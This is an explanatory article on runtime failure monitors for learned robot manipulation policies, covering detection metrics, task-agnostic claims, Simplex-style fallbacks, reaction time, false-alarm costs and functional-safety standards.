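# Runtime failure monitors for deployed robots, task-agnostic and task-specific

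## Robot policies, failures and runtime monitors

A runtime monitor watches a robot while it works and raises an alarm when the robot is failing or seems about to fail. Task-agnostic monitors compute the same quantity whatever the robot is doing, such as joint speed or the unfamiliarity of a camera image, while task-specific monitors test whether the robot has done a particular task. Both kinds matter more now that neural networks control many research robots, because designers cannot list in advance all the ways such a network can fail.

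### A policy at work

A robot's policy is the program that turns its observations into actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes how researchers usually make a policy by training a deep neural network to imitate human operators as they demonstrate tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this type, built on a model that already handles images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so the same VLA can put a red mug on a shelf or close a drawer, depending on the instruction.

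Many such policies output a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in one step. In Agia's notation, the policy predicts *h* actions, the robot executes the first *k*, and the policy then predicts another *h* from a new observation. If *h* is 16 and *k* is 8, the first chunk holds sixteen small movements towards the mug. The arm makes eight of them, and the second chunk starts from the arm's new position. The last eight actions of the first chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the second, and some monitors compare the two predictions for those moments. The arm also moves on old information between observations, for 0.4 seconds at twenty actions per second.

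A rollout is one attempt at the task. It ends when the policy stops or a time limit runs out. A success predicate then determines whether the attempt worked. For the mug task, it might require that the mug is upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go.

Rollouts fail for ordinary reasons. According to Agia, VLAs remain sensitive to the shape, position and appearance of objects, the lighting and the phrasing of the instruction, among other things. Errors also compound. For example, a slightly inaccurate grasp leaves the mug tilted, and because the demonstrations contained no tilted mug, the next action chunk is worse than the last.

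### Task failure and hazard

A task failure means the mug is not on the shelf at the end. A hazard means the robot may harm someone or something, for instance by pressing on the shelf until it breaks. Either can occur without the other, though everyday speech and many papers that use the word "safety" do not distinguish them.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured all four combinations in 66 simulated scenarios. The table gives the rate of each combination for the strongest and weakest of the four policies compared in full. The strongest was OpenVLA-oft, a version of the open-source VLA OpenVLA, and the weakest was ACT, a policy trained purely by imitation. The mug examples are added for illustration.

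| Outcome | Example with the mug | OpenVLA-oft | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | The mug is on the shelf and nothing else has moved | 42% | 20% |
| Unsafe success | The mug is on the shelf, but the arm hit a glass on the way | 6% | 12% |
| Safe failure | The arm halts short of the mug | 37% | 31% |
| Unsafe failure | The arm drops the mug on someone's foot | 15% | 37% |

A policy with a lower success rate can also be less safe. ACT succeeded less often than OpenVLA-oft, and more than one in three of its successes were unsafe, compared with one in eight of OpenVLA-oft's. Violations also occurred in 54% of ACT's failures, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-oft's.

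Policies that rarely fail their tasks can still behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety clauses to the scoring of two existing simulated benchmarks, which are otherwise unchanged. A rollout counts as unsafe if, for example, contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a bystander object moves more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies that completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a clause in 18 to 28% of rollouts. In a kitchen benchmark, 38 to 56% of the successful rollouts broke one. A rollout counts as unsafe whether the robot nudges a salt shaker by 6 millimetres or strikes something hard, and Fan and colleagues describe their limits as simulator proxies, not certification standards. The figures are therefore good evidence that successful rollouts can include violations, but weaker evidence about how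 much damage a real robot would do.

A robot can also become less hazardous without losing task performance. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a wrapper for existing VLAs that rolls back risky movements. With OpenVLA-oft, it cut the rate of body-level hazards from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success went from 67.7% to 68.2%. At the extreme, a robot can do nothing. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) argue that a robot in the field should often decline to run its policy, and accept a poor score, when it has no assurance of safety.

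Formal logic makes this distinction more precise. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while people occupy it and must eventually visit the break room. The first requirement is a safety property, and the second is a guarantee property. A monitor can detect a safety violation as soon as it happens, but it can't confirm a guarantee violation while the robot might still reach the break room. Benchmarks therefore set a time limit, which turns "eventually" into "before the deadline". This leaves a monitor for task failure with three options: wait for the deadline, recognise a state from which the task can no longer be completed, such as a broken mug, or predict the failure.

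### Detecting a failure and predicting one

A monitor detects a failure if it raises an alarm once a mug is on the floor, and predicts one if it raises the alarm while the mug is still slipping in the gripper. The literature uses "failure detection" for both. Agia's formal definition describes prediction, since at each step the detector uses the history so far to classify whether the policy will fail *if it continues* for the remaining steps. Once the robot reacts to an alarm, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so a clean test needs rollouts that run to the end regardless of any alarms.

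*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor with a detector and a predictor. The detector maps the current camera images to a risk between 0 and 1. The predictor also receives the policy's proposed action chunk, estimates the detector's internal representation after the robot executes those actions, and computes the risk of that future state. The argument for the predictor is that the current images alone don't determine the outcome. For example, a robot that has grasped a mug at a slight tilt may steady it or knock it against a shelf, depending on which chunk it executes.

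Both parts are trained with only the final outcome of each rollout as the label. The target is 0 at every step of a successful rollout. In a failed rollout, it rises linearly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. People don't have to mark where each failure began, but the method is crude because the target rises the same way whether the rollout went wrong at the start or at the very end.

On ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the first alarm in failed rollouts came on average 45% of the way through with the detector alone, 41% with the predictor alone, and 33% when either could raise it (a missed failure counts as 100%). With a second VLA, π0, the figures were 47%, 46% and 40%. In these tests, the predictor alone gave only slightly earlier warning than the detector alone. The two tended to catch different failures early, and most of the gain came from running them together.

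### Score, threshold and response

A monitor computes a failure score at each moment and triggers a response when the score exceeds a threshold. For the mug, the score might be the distance between the current image and images from earlier successful attempts, and the response might be to stop and call a person.

Scores change between phases of a task even when the robot is succeeding, because the wrist camera's view changes abruptly as the gripper closes. Liu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time and set it using successful rollouts held out from training. One of their methods for setting it is conformal prediction, which bounds the false alarm rate as long as new rollouts resemble the held-out ones.

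Measures of failure detection do not cover how the robot responds to a detected failure, so the response needs separate evaluation. *SAFE*, a failure classifier that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, suggests three responses: stop, backtrack or ask for help. *SafeLoop* compares two of them, using that classifier for both. Stopping gave 56.3% task success and 10.7% object-level hazards, while backtracking gave 58.0% and 9.9%. Because the classifier was the same, its score does not explain this small difference.

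### Measures of a monitor's quality

An invented set of ten rollouts of the mug task illustrates the usual measures. Four rollouts failed and six succeeded. The table lists them by their highest failure score and gives the time of the first alarm at a threshold of 0.6.

| Rollout | Outcome | Highest score | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 0.95 | 30% of the way through |
| 2 | Failed | 0.80 | 50% |
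| 3 | Succeeded | 0.75 | 60% |
| 4 | Failed | 0.70 | 70% |
| 5 | Succeeded | 0.50 | None |
| 6 | Succeeded | 0.45 | None |
| 7 | Failed | 0.40 | None |
| 8 | Succeeded | 0.30 | None |
| 9 | Succeeded | 0.20 | None |
| 10 | Succeeded | 0.10 | None |

The true positive rate is the share of failures that the monitor caught, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of successes that it interrupted, 1 of 6, or 0.17. The true negative rate is the share of successes that it did not interrupt, 5 of 6, or 0.83. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, or 0.79. It is useful because plain accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

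AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs, and the failed rollout scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch all four failures but interrupt three of the six successes. Balanced accuracy would then be 0.75, while the AUROC would stay at 0.83. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but someone still has to find it.

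Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout. It averages 50% of the rollout over the three failures caught. Liu and colleagues count a missed failure as 100%, which raises the average to 62.5%. They also combine timing and false alarms in one number, balanced time-weighted accuracy. Each caught failure scores one minus its detection time as a fraction of the rollout, and each missed failure scores zero. The average score over all failures is then averaged with the true negative rate. For the invented monitor, the average score is 0.375 and the balanced time-weighted accuracy is 0.60.

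Monitors that raise alarms earlier can be less accurate, as the comparisons in *ReAP* show. With π0, Diff-DAgger, which monitors the policy's uncertainty about its actions, raised the earliest alarms, on average 16% of the way through failed rollouts. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.53, so the alarms were early because they were almost indiscriminate. With OpenVLA, FIPER had better balanced accuracy than the complete ReAP monitor (0.81 against 0.77) but detected failures later, on average 81% of the way through the rollout against 33%. An operator would prefer ReAP for saving the mug, but FIPER if they only wanted a reliable log of failures.

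None of these measures account for how often the robot fails, but the share of alarms that are genuine depends on it. If the invented monitor ran during 1,000 attempts by a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, it would catch about 38 of the 50 failures and interrupt about 158 of the 950 successes, so roughly one alarm in five would be genuine.

### Five questions about "task-agnostic"

A task-agnostic monitor computes its score in the same way whatever the task, with no description of the goal written for that task. Papers use the word more loosely, and a monitor that fits the definition may still need a good deal of work before it can watch a new task. Five questions bring this out:

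- Does the monitor read the instruction or the goal at run time?
- Did its training need data from this task?
- Did its threshold need data from this task?
- Does it work with one policy only?
- Does it work on one robot body only?

The table applies them to five common monitor designs. A novelty detector learns only from successful rollouts and scores how much the current situation differs from them. A VLM judge is a general-purpose vision-language model that answers questions about images or video of the robot's work.

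| Monitor | Reads the goal? | Training data from this task? | Threshold from this task? | One policy only? | One body only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity limit | No | No training | No | No | Yes, for joint speeds |
| Novelty detector | Not directly | Yes, successes | Yes, usually | If it uses the policy's internal features | Usually |
| Failure classifier trained on many tasks | Not directly | No, by design | Depends on the calibration rollouts | If it uses the policy's internal features | Usually |
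| VLM judge | Yes | No | No, if it answers yes or no | No | No |
| Scripted success predicate | Yes, in its code | No, but a person writes it for the task | Yes, as tolerances | No | Mostly no |

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a novelty detector that measures how unlikely a VLA's last-layer features are, given the features of its training data. The detector doesn't receive the instruction directly, but the VLA has already processed it, so the features depend on both the instruction and the image.

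The second question also separates needing no failure data from needing no data from the task. *VLA-FAIL* claims to need no failure data, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put the same aim in their title, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* This is convenient because failures are expensive to collect and sometimes break things, but such a detector may still need successful runs of the task it monitors. Agia says that Sentinel, a monitor that pairs a check on the consistency of action chunks with a VLM judge, needs neither failure data nor "task-specific supervision". But building Sentinel takes a set of successful rollouts and a description of the task, so by the five questions it is task-specific both at run time and in its threshold.

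The velocity limit comes closest to being task-agnostic, but even a limit of this kind can depend on the task. Fan and colleagues had to switch off their 15-degree tilt limit for sliding a wine bottle into a rack, because the task requires tilt. They handle this with tags on each task and a shared set of rules for which clauses apply. Tilt is computed the same way for every task, but whether the limit applies depends on the task. A general limit without such tags must either be loose enough for the most vigorous task or stop the robot during legitimate work.

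### TAIL-Safe as a test case

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, describes a monitor with "task-agnostic" in its name. The monitor uses three criteria. Visibility is high when the target object is near the centre of the camera image. Recognizability is high when the policy's internal encoding of the image is close to the encodings of the demonstrations. Graspability is high when the proposed action brings the gripper close to a good grasp of the object.

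A small network, WeightNet, changes the weights of the three scores as the task proceeds, because the gripper hides the object at the moment of grasping. The weighted sum minus a threshold τ gives a momentary score *h*. A second network estimates *Q*, the lowest value that *h* will reach between now and the end of the rollout (with a slight discount for later moments). If *Q* is zero or more, the robot executes the policy's action. Otherwise, the system first adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises *Q*.

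Ahmed and Begum state the criteria for "any manipulation task that involves grasping an object" and add that pushing or pouring would need some other geometric criterion in place of graspability. That already confines the word to a family of tasks. The five questions narrow it further:

- **Goal at run time.** TAIL-Safe reads no written instruction, but it has to know which object is the target in order to segment it from the image. In the test with several candies on the table, that information is half the task.
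- **Training data.** Each task took 45 demonstrations and about 500 rollouts in a simulated copy of the scene, some 40% of them failures, all labelled by whether the task succeeded.
- **Threshold.** The network learned τ from labelled rollouts as well.
- **Policy.** Recognizability uses the policy's own image encoder, and *Q* describes how one fixed policy will behave.
- **Robot body.** The simulated copy contains a model of the Franka arm, and the networks take that arm's joint readings and commands.

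In a comparison within the paper, the same three criteria with equal, fixed weights instead of learned ones recognised none of 152 safe rollouts as safe, although their AUROC was still 0.935. They ranked the rollouts well, but the threshold between safe and unsafe was wrong. The criteria's formulas carry over from one grasping task to the next, but turning them into alarms took data from the task.

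"Safe" in this paper also means that the task will succeed. None of the three criteria measures contact force, speed or the distance to a person, so a positive *Q* is evidence about whether the mug will reach the gripper but provides little evidence about the safety of a person's hand between them.

On the real arm, with objects displaced by up to 5 centimetres and rotated by up to 30 degrees, the bare policy succeeded in 20 to 25% of attempts and the monitored policy in all 50 on each of two tasks. However, several details call for caution. A success rate of 25.0% in 50 attempts would be 12.5 successes, which is impossible. The warning comes 410 milliseconds before failure according to the main text, but 23 milliseconds according to the appendix, which is less than one control step. WeightNet's reported accuracy of 99.3% comes from a set of 152 safe and 118 unsafe rollouts, the same numbers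 as in its training set, so it may not apply to new rollouts. Fifty successes in 50 attempts are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%. In the conference programme, the abstract by Ahmed and Begum still describes a set of states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed". The published paper uses "empirically succeeds" instead and limits the claim to conditions like those in the simulated copy.

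They report that preparing the monitor takes about three hours of computing: twenty minutes to build the simulated scene, two hours of rollouts and 45 minutes of training. A second grasping task would need the same computing time again and its own demonstrations, while a pouring task would first need a new criterion.

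## Why check a robot while it works

The usual argument for a cheap runtime monitor has four premises:

1. Engineers cannot verify a large learned policy exhaustively before they deploy it.
2. They cannot list all its failures in advance either.
3. A monitor can be much simpler than the policy it watches, so it is cheaper to build and easier to trust.
4. An alarm is useful if the robot has a fallback and enough time to reach it. The fallback is whatever the robot does after an alarm, such as stopping, retreating, retrying or calling a person.

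The limits of verification are well documented. How useful a monitor is depends largely on whether it is simpler than the system it checks and whether the robot has a safe fallback, and both vary from robot to robot.

### The limits of verification

Model checking, a standard way to verify a program, explores every possible execution of a model of that program. It either confirms that all of them meet the specification or produces one that doesn't. The number of states to explore grows combinatorially with the size of the system. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many current verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. Modern robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to analyse.

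Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Falsification searches for a starting state from which the policy breaks its specification, but failing to find one proves little. Runtime monitoring needs even less computation, because a monitor evaluates only the execution in progress. However, it provides no guarantee before deployment, and it may detect a violation only as it happens.

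Policies are hard to verify, but that alone is no reason to trust a monitor. Many monitors are neural networks too, and engineers cannot verify them exhaustively either. Adding such a monitor can still be a large improvement, but only measurements can show whether it is.

### Failures that nobody listed

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, treat any departure from normal execution as an anomaly. In their main experiment, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist reaches for a door handle. They recorded 3,700 images, mostly from normal runs, and trained a network to turn each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. During a run, the detector converts the current image the same way and uses its distance from the most similar stored image as the failure score.

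The robot then tries three responses in order: it pauses for four or five seconds, shifts the arm by about 2 centimetres, and restarts from a position that has led to success before. In 20 trials with disturbances such as a hand in front of the camera, the policy alone never reached the handle. With detection and recovery, it succeeded in 15.

However, a departure from normal is not the same as a failure. The robot's own motion blurred some images and set off false alarms. The detector also missed a collision between the gripper and the handle, and missed collisions of this kind caused most of the remaining failures. Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force measurements or sound. A monitor of this type needs no list of failures, but it can only detect failures that change the signal it reads, so a monitor that uses only a camera will miss some.

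### Simplex and SOTER

Before large robot policies existed, control engineers already had a design for using components they couldn't verify, called the Simplex architecture. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts. An advanced controller performs well but has no guarantee, and may contain machine learning. A safe controller is less capable but certified. A decision module, also certified, monitors the robot's state, switches to the safe controller when the advanced one is about to make the robot unsafe, and switches back afterwards. If the safe controller and decision module work as specified, the robot stays safe however badly the advanced controller behaves.

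The decision module must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 0.5 metres to stop. If the module checks the drone's position every tenth of a second, the drone may cover another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the module must switch at least 0.7 metres from the wall. The calculation is simple because the wall's position, the drone's speed and its braking rate are all known.

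SOTER implements Simplex on the Robot Operating System, a software framework that many robots use. In a simulated test, a drone visited points on a five-by-five grid surrounded by walls. The planner had no information about the walls and sometimes chose points very close to them. The decision module checked a set number of upcoming waypoints, and if any was too close to a wall, the safe controller flew the drone back to the middle. Checking two waypoints ahead instead of one kept the drone further from the walls but restricted its movement more.

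In a second simulation, two wheeled robots each had three monitors, for battery level, the boundary of the grid and collisions. The fallbacks were, respectively, to drive to the charging station, skip to the next destination, and wait for the other robot to finish. These can conflict, since a robot that waits may run down its battery. Shivakumar and colleagues ranked the monitors by hand, with collisions first and battery last, and left a systematic method for future work.

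### Monitors that fail together with the policy

SOTER's check on waypoints is much simpler than the controller it guards, but learned monitors are not always simpler than the policies they check. For the door handle, Santhanam and colleagues used a small convolutional network in the policy and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, in the detector, so the monitor was larger than the policy. A VLA with billions of parameters would be larger than this monitor, but ResNet-50 would be just as hard to verify.

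A monitor's size matters less than its independence from the policy it checks. If the two are not independent, a single fault can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts and its monitor misses one failure in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the failure, 5 failures go undetected. But if a dirty lens causes 10 of the 50 failures, and the monitor uses the same camera and misses all 10, then with 4 misses among the other 40, 14 failures go undetected, nearly three times as many.

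The door policy and its detector both depended on the wrist camera. A monitor can also share the policy's internal features, as *SAFE* and *VLA-FAIL* do. If the policy's image encoder represents a glass table as empty space, the monitor receives the same representation. Adding sensors does not always help. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that several estimates can agree and still be wrong if they all rely on the same faulty calibration.

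Engineers can reduce the overlap between the robot's failures and the monitor's by giving the monitor a different kind of measurement. For example, a balance under the container can check whether a robot has transferred liquid, and camera errors don't affect its reading. Running the monitor on separate computing hardware protects it against crashes and power faults, but a dirty lens can still cause errors in both the robot and the monitor if they share a camera.

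### Why a manipulation policy often has no verified backup

Simplex depends on a fallback that engineers have shown to be safe. The drone has one because the middle of the room is always safe and a simple controller can fly there. A robot arm holding a full mug over the edge of a table has no obvious equivalent. If it opens the gripper, the mug falls. If it retreats, it may drag something along. If it freezes, the mug stays in the air, which is acceptable for a while but not if the grasp is slipping.

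Proving that one of these responses is safe would require a model of the contact between gripper and mug, the weight of the contents and everything within reach. The robot usually has to estimate these from its cameras, so the backup would depend on the same kind of learned perception that made the policy hard to verify. Teams usually don't have a simpler controller that can finish the task either, which tends to be why they use a learned policy.

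Physical contact also limits what a retry can do. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose grip slips while it opens a vial. The threads may already be partly loose, so moving the arm back to its earlier position doesn't restore the original situation. The robot should keep the vial supported and limit the load on it before gathering evidence about what to do next. Some actions can't be undone. Once a robot has mixed in the wrong reagent, an alarm can only help save the next sample, so the monitor should check the reagent before the robot adds it.

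Santhanam and colleagues' experiments used practical but unverified recovery steps. Restarting from a good position was the most effective, leading to success after 9 of 42 attempts. Pausing led to success after 3 of 48 attempts, and small shifts after 3 of 45. In a second task, putting an object in a bowl with an existing general-purpose policy, success under disturbance rose from 12 to 15 of 25 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiments also did not include a comparison with a robot that restarts after a fixed time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the detector.

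### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power is usually a good fallback for a robot arm bolted to the floor of a fenced cell. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the older research on robot safety assumed such closed environments, where someone can press an emergency stop. In a home or café, people and robots share the space, and stopping the robot does not clean up spilled coffee or free a person it has trapped against a counter.

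Some robots are hazardous when they stop. A humanoid needs power to balance, and some models weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kilograms). "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint in July 2026. The makers quoted there said they knew of no serious injury from a humanoid. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound robot first tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting arms on a heavy wheeled base.

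*Physical AI* adds examples of robots without legs. An arm carrying a load may have to keep holding it, and a moving platform may need to slow down gradually. When two robots carry a beam together, stopping one may make them drop it. A good fallback therefore depends on the robot's body and what it is doing. This weakens the case for fully task-agnostic monitoring, because the right response to the same alarm may differ between tasks.

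### Time to react

An alarm also has to arrive early enough for the robot to respond. The time from the first sign of trouble to the end of the robot's response includes the wait for the next measurement, the computation, the transmission of the command and the physical stop.

Santhanam and colleagues' detector processed 15 images a second on a laptop with a graphics processor. If trouble starts just after the camera takes an image, the next image comes 67 milliseconds later, and processing it takes up to another 67. If the arm then takes 100 milliseconds to stop, which is an assumed figure, the total is about 0.23 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second could travel almost 12 centimetres in that time. If the monitor runs only when the policy predicts a new action chunk, the wait for the next measurement could be 0.4 seconds, during which the arm could travel up to 20 centimetres.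 The two warning times reported for TAIL-Safe are 410 milliseconds, which would leave time for such a stop, and 23 milliseconds, which would pass before this detector had finished processing one image.

A slow monitor can still be useful for failures that don't need an immediate response. If a robot fails to dispense any liquid, it can discover this several seconds later and try again. A jammed joint or a hand in the gripper's path needs a quick check that runs close to the motors.

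The monitor can also crash, and a crashed monitor raises no alarm, just like one that has found nothing wrong. One remedy in *Physical AI* is to let the robot's permission to act expire. The local controller accepts commands only for a limited period and starts the fallback when that period ends, even if no alarm arrives. *Physical AI* recommends testing this, for example by cutting the network or by freezing the monitoring program while the signal that reports it as running continues.

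### Four costs

A monitor costs computation, training data, engineering for each task, and false alarms. The door-handle experiment provides figures for all four.

The computation was modest, at 15 images a second on a laptop, though it grows with the number of stored images. Preparing the data took more effort. Besides the 3,700 images for the detector, Santhanam and colleagues labelled 692 images to set the threshold, about a fifth of them anomalous. They note that normal images alone could set a threshold, though less precisely. The restart procedure also needed 45 starting positions that had led to success.

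Much of this work did not carry over to the second task. The bowl task needed 2,440 new images of normal execution and another 470 to choose a threshold, which was 50.0, compared with 29.7 for the door handle. The method is described as "policy-agnostic", and it worked with two very different policies, but each task needed its own images and threshold.

The false-alarm test used 467 further images, 96 of which showed an anomaly. The reported precision of 73.8% and recall of 82.3% mean that the monitor caught 79 anomalous images, missed 17, and raised false alarms on 28 of the 371 normal images. These errors were clustered, because blur affects several images in a row, but at 15 images a second they would average about one false alarm per second of normal work. An unfiltered alarm at that rate would be a nuisance.

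People ignore alarms that are usually wrong, or look for ways to switch them off. For example, according to NVIDIA, an autonomous forklift's own safety sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, making it crawl or stop while loading a trailer. Muting those sensors makes the forklift productive again but removes the protection. *Physical AI* recommends reporting false stops per scheduled hour of operation, which is more useful to a warehouse manager than an error rate per image.

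### A task with fifty stages

Small improvements at each stage of a long task can have a large effect overall. *Physical AI* illustrates this with a task of 50 stages. Let *p* be the probability that a stage succeeds at first, *d* the probability that the monitor detects a failure, and *r* the probability that the robot recovers after detection. The probability of getting through the stage is then

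*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

With *p* = 0.98, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, the robot completes each stage with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.72 = 0.9944. Its probability of completing a task with 50 independent stages is 0.9944⁵⁰, or about 76%. Without detection and recovery, that probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and halving the policy's failure rate to 1% per stage would raise it only to 61%.

The table varies detection and recovery while *p* stays at 0.98.

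| Detection | Recovery | Success per stage | Success over 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9800 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9836 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9840 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9880 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9944 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9960 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9980 | 90% |

Detection and recovery matter equally in this formula because it multiplies them, so improving the weaker one helps more. When recovery works one time in five, a perfect detector adds only one percentage point over a good one. Such a low recovery rate is realistic, since about 21% of the door robot's restarts led to success. Research on failure detection mostly reports detector quality, but a better fallback would probably help many robots more.

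The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the monitor also raises an alarm in 5% of the stages that are going well, and the unnecessary recovery spoils the stage one time in five. Success per stage falls from 0.9944 to 0.9846, and success over the whole task falls from 76% to 46%. At a false alarm rate of a little over 7%, the robot would do no better than without the monitor. A harmless fallback, such as a short pause, would avoid most of this loss, though each pause takes time.

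*Physical AI* presents its figures as an illustration, not a measurement, and states that they assume independent stages and recovery that leaves no hidden damage. A calibration error violates the independence assumption because it can spoil many stages in the same run and cause the monitor to err at each one. The formula also leaves out time, so a robot could complete most tasks and still produce very little per hour.

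### Functional safety and failure detection

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. A typical safety function cuts power to a robot's motors when someone opens the gate to its cell. The function's designers identify the hazard, define the action that prevents it, and show how reliably the system performs that action. They also analyze faults in the safety function itself, such as a broken wire or corrupted memory.

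Research on failure detectors reports measures such as AUROC, which don't cover broken wires. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, also sets reliability requirements at four integrity levels. Even at the lowest level, a safety function that is rarely called on must fail less than one time in ten when it is needed. The door-handle detector missed 17 of 96 anomalous images, or 18%. This is a respectable research result, but it falls short of that level. The comparison is rough, since one anomaly spans many images and the detector needs to catch only some of them.

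### What the standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine because the hazards also depend on the tool and the workplace. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition replaces the 2011 one and clarifies the functional safety requirements. The Robot Report says these requirements were previously implied and are now explicit. According to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, a blog post by the supplier Servo Dynamics, the new edition requires over twenty safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011. Part 1 does not apply to consumer products, healthcare robots or service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover many of the settings that VLA developers have in mind.

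Robots that balance have no dedicated ISO safety standard yet. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't address their hazards. ISO is drafting a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), for robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited. In June 2026, it was still a committee draft under consultation, with publication expected in mid-2028, according to a report in Mint.

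The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes between AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. A learned detector that triggers a robot's protective stop would be AI inside a safety function. A fixed speed limit around a VLA would be a conventional function guarding an AI system, and it would not require establishing a neural network's reliability.

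The 2024 report describes methods but sets no requirements. A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them for the same three uses of AI, alongside the existing standards for functional safety. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's page on Part 1, still listed that part as a project in May 2026. The comment period on Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification appears, a manufacturer that wants to use a neural network in a safety function has guidance but no finished set of requirements.

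### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, which combines hardware, software and inspection services. The hardware includes a "safety island", a part of the chip that has its own power, clock and connections and is isolated from the processors that run the AI. The safety program should therefore keep running if a fault stops those processors.

The software includes a design for the forklift problem. Cameras around the loading bay feed an AI system that tracks people and vehicles and sends the results to a small program on the safety island. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the program mutes the forklift's own safety sensors so the forklift can work at full speed. When a worker enters the area, the program turns the sensors back on.

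A separate monitor checks the cameras for blocked views, lost connections and images unlike those the AI was trained on, such as when a light has gone out. If it detects a problem, the program also returns the forklift to its own sensors. This resembles Simplex, because the forklift already has a cautious backup it can return to at any time. Cameras in the building are also less likely to share faults with the sensors on the vehicle.

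However, a missed detection has worse consequences here than in most failure monitors. When a monitor that only adds alarms misses a failure, the robot is no worse off than without it, but if this system misses a worker, the forklift continues with its protection switched off. Safety therefore depends on how often the cameras miss a person and how often the image monitor misses bad conditions. NVIDIA's announcement gives neither rate, and it claims higher throughput and more reliable protection without measurements to support them.

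Certification was also incomplete at launch. NVIDIA says the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the chip, the operating system and the sensor connection. Halos Core, the base of the operating system, was available only in early access. NVIDIA's own laboratory can issue an inspection certificate, but NVIDIA says customers take it to an outside agency for final certification. Halos may make it easier to run a learned monitor on reliable hardware, but the customer still has to show that the monitor is reliable.

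### What a learned detector can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A learned failure detector can support some of the specific claims in that argument.

| Claim | Can a learned failure detector support it? |
|---|---|
| The robot stops or asks for help in most failures of the tested kinds | Yes, for conditions like those in the test |
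| The robot causes fewer hazards with the monitor than without it | Yes, if the test counted hazards as well as task failures |
| The robot stops when conditions differ from those in the test | Partly, since the detector will miss some unfamiliar conditions |
| The robot never presses on a person with more than a given force | No, this takes a force limit and a verified response |
| The robot is safe as long as there is no alarm | No, because the detector may have missed a hazard or crashed |
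| The policy and the monitor rarely fail at the same time | Only with separate evidence about common causes |

The claim that monitors reduce hazards is probably the most valuable, but detection studies support it least often because their labels usually record only whether the task succeeded. To test it, an engineer would need rollouts that record contact, speed and distance to people, with and without the monitor, and with the fallback that the deployed robot will use. A few dozen rollouts would not be enough to show that an injury is rare.

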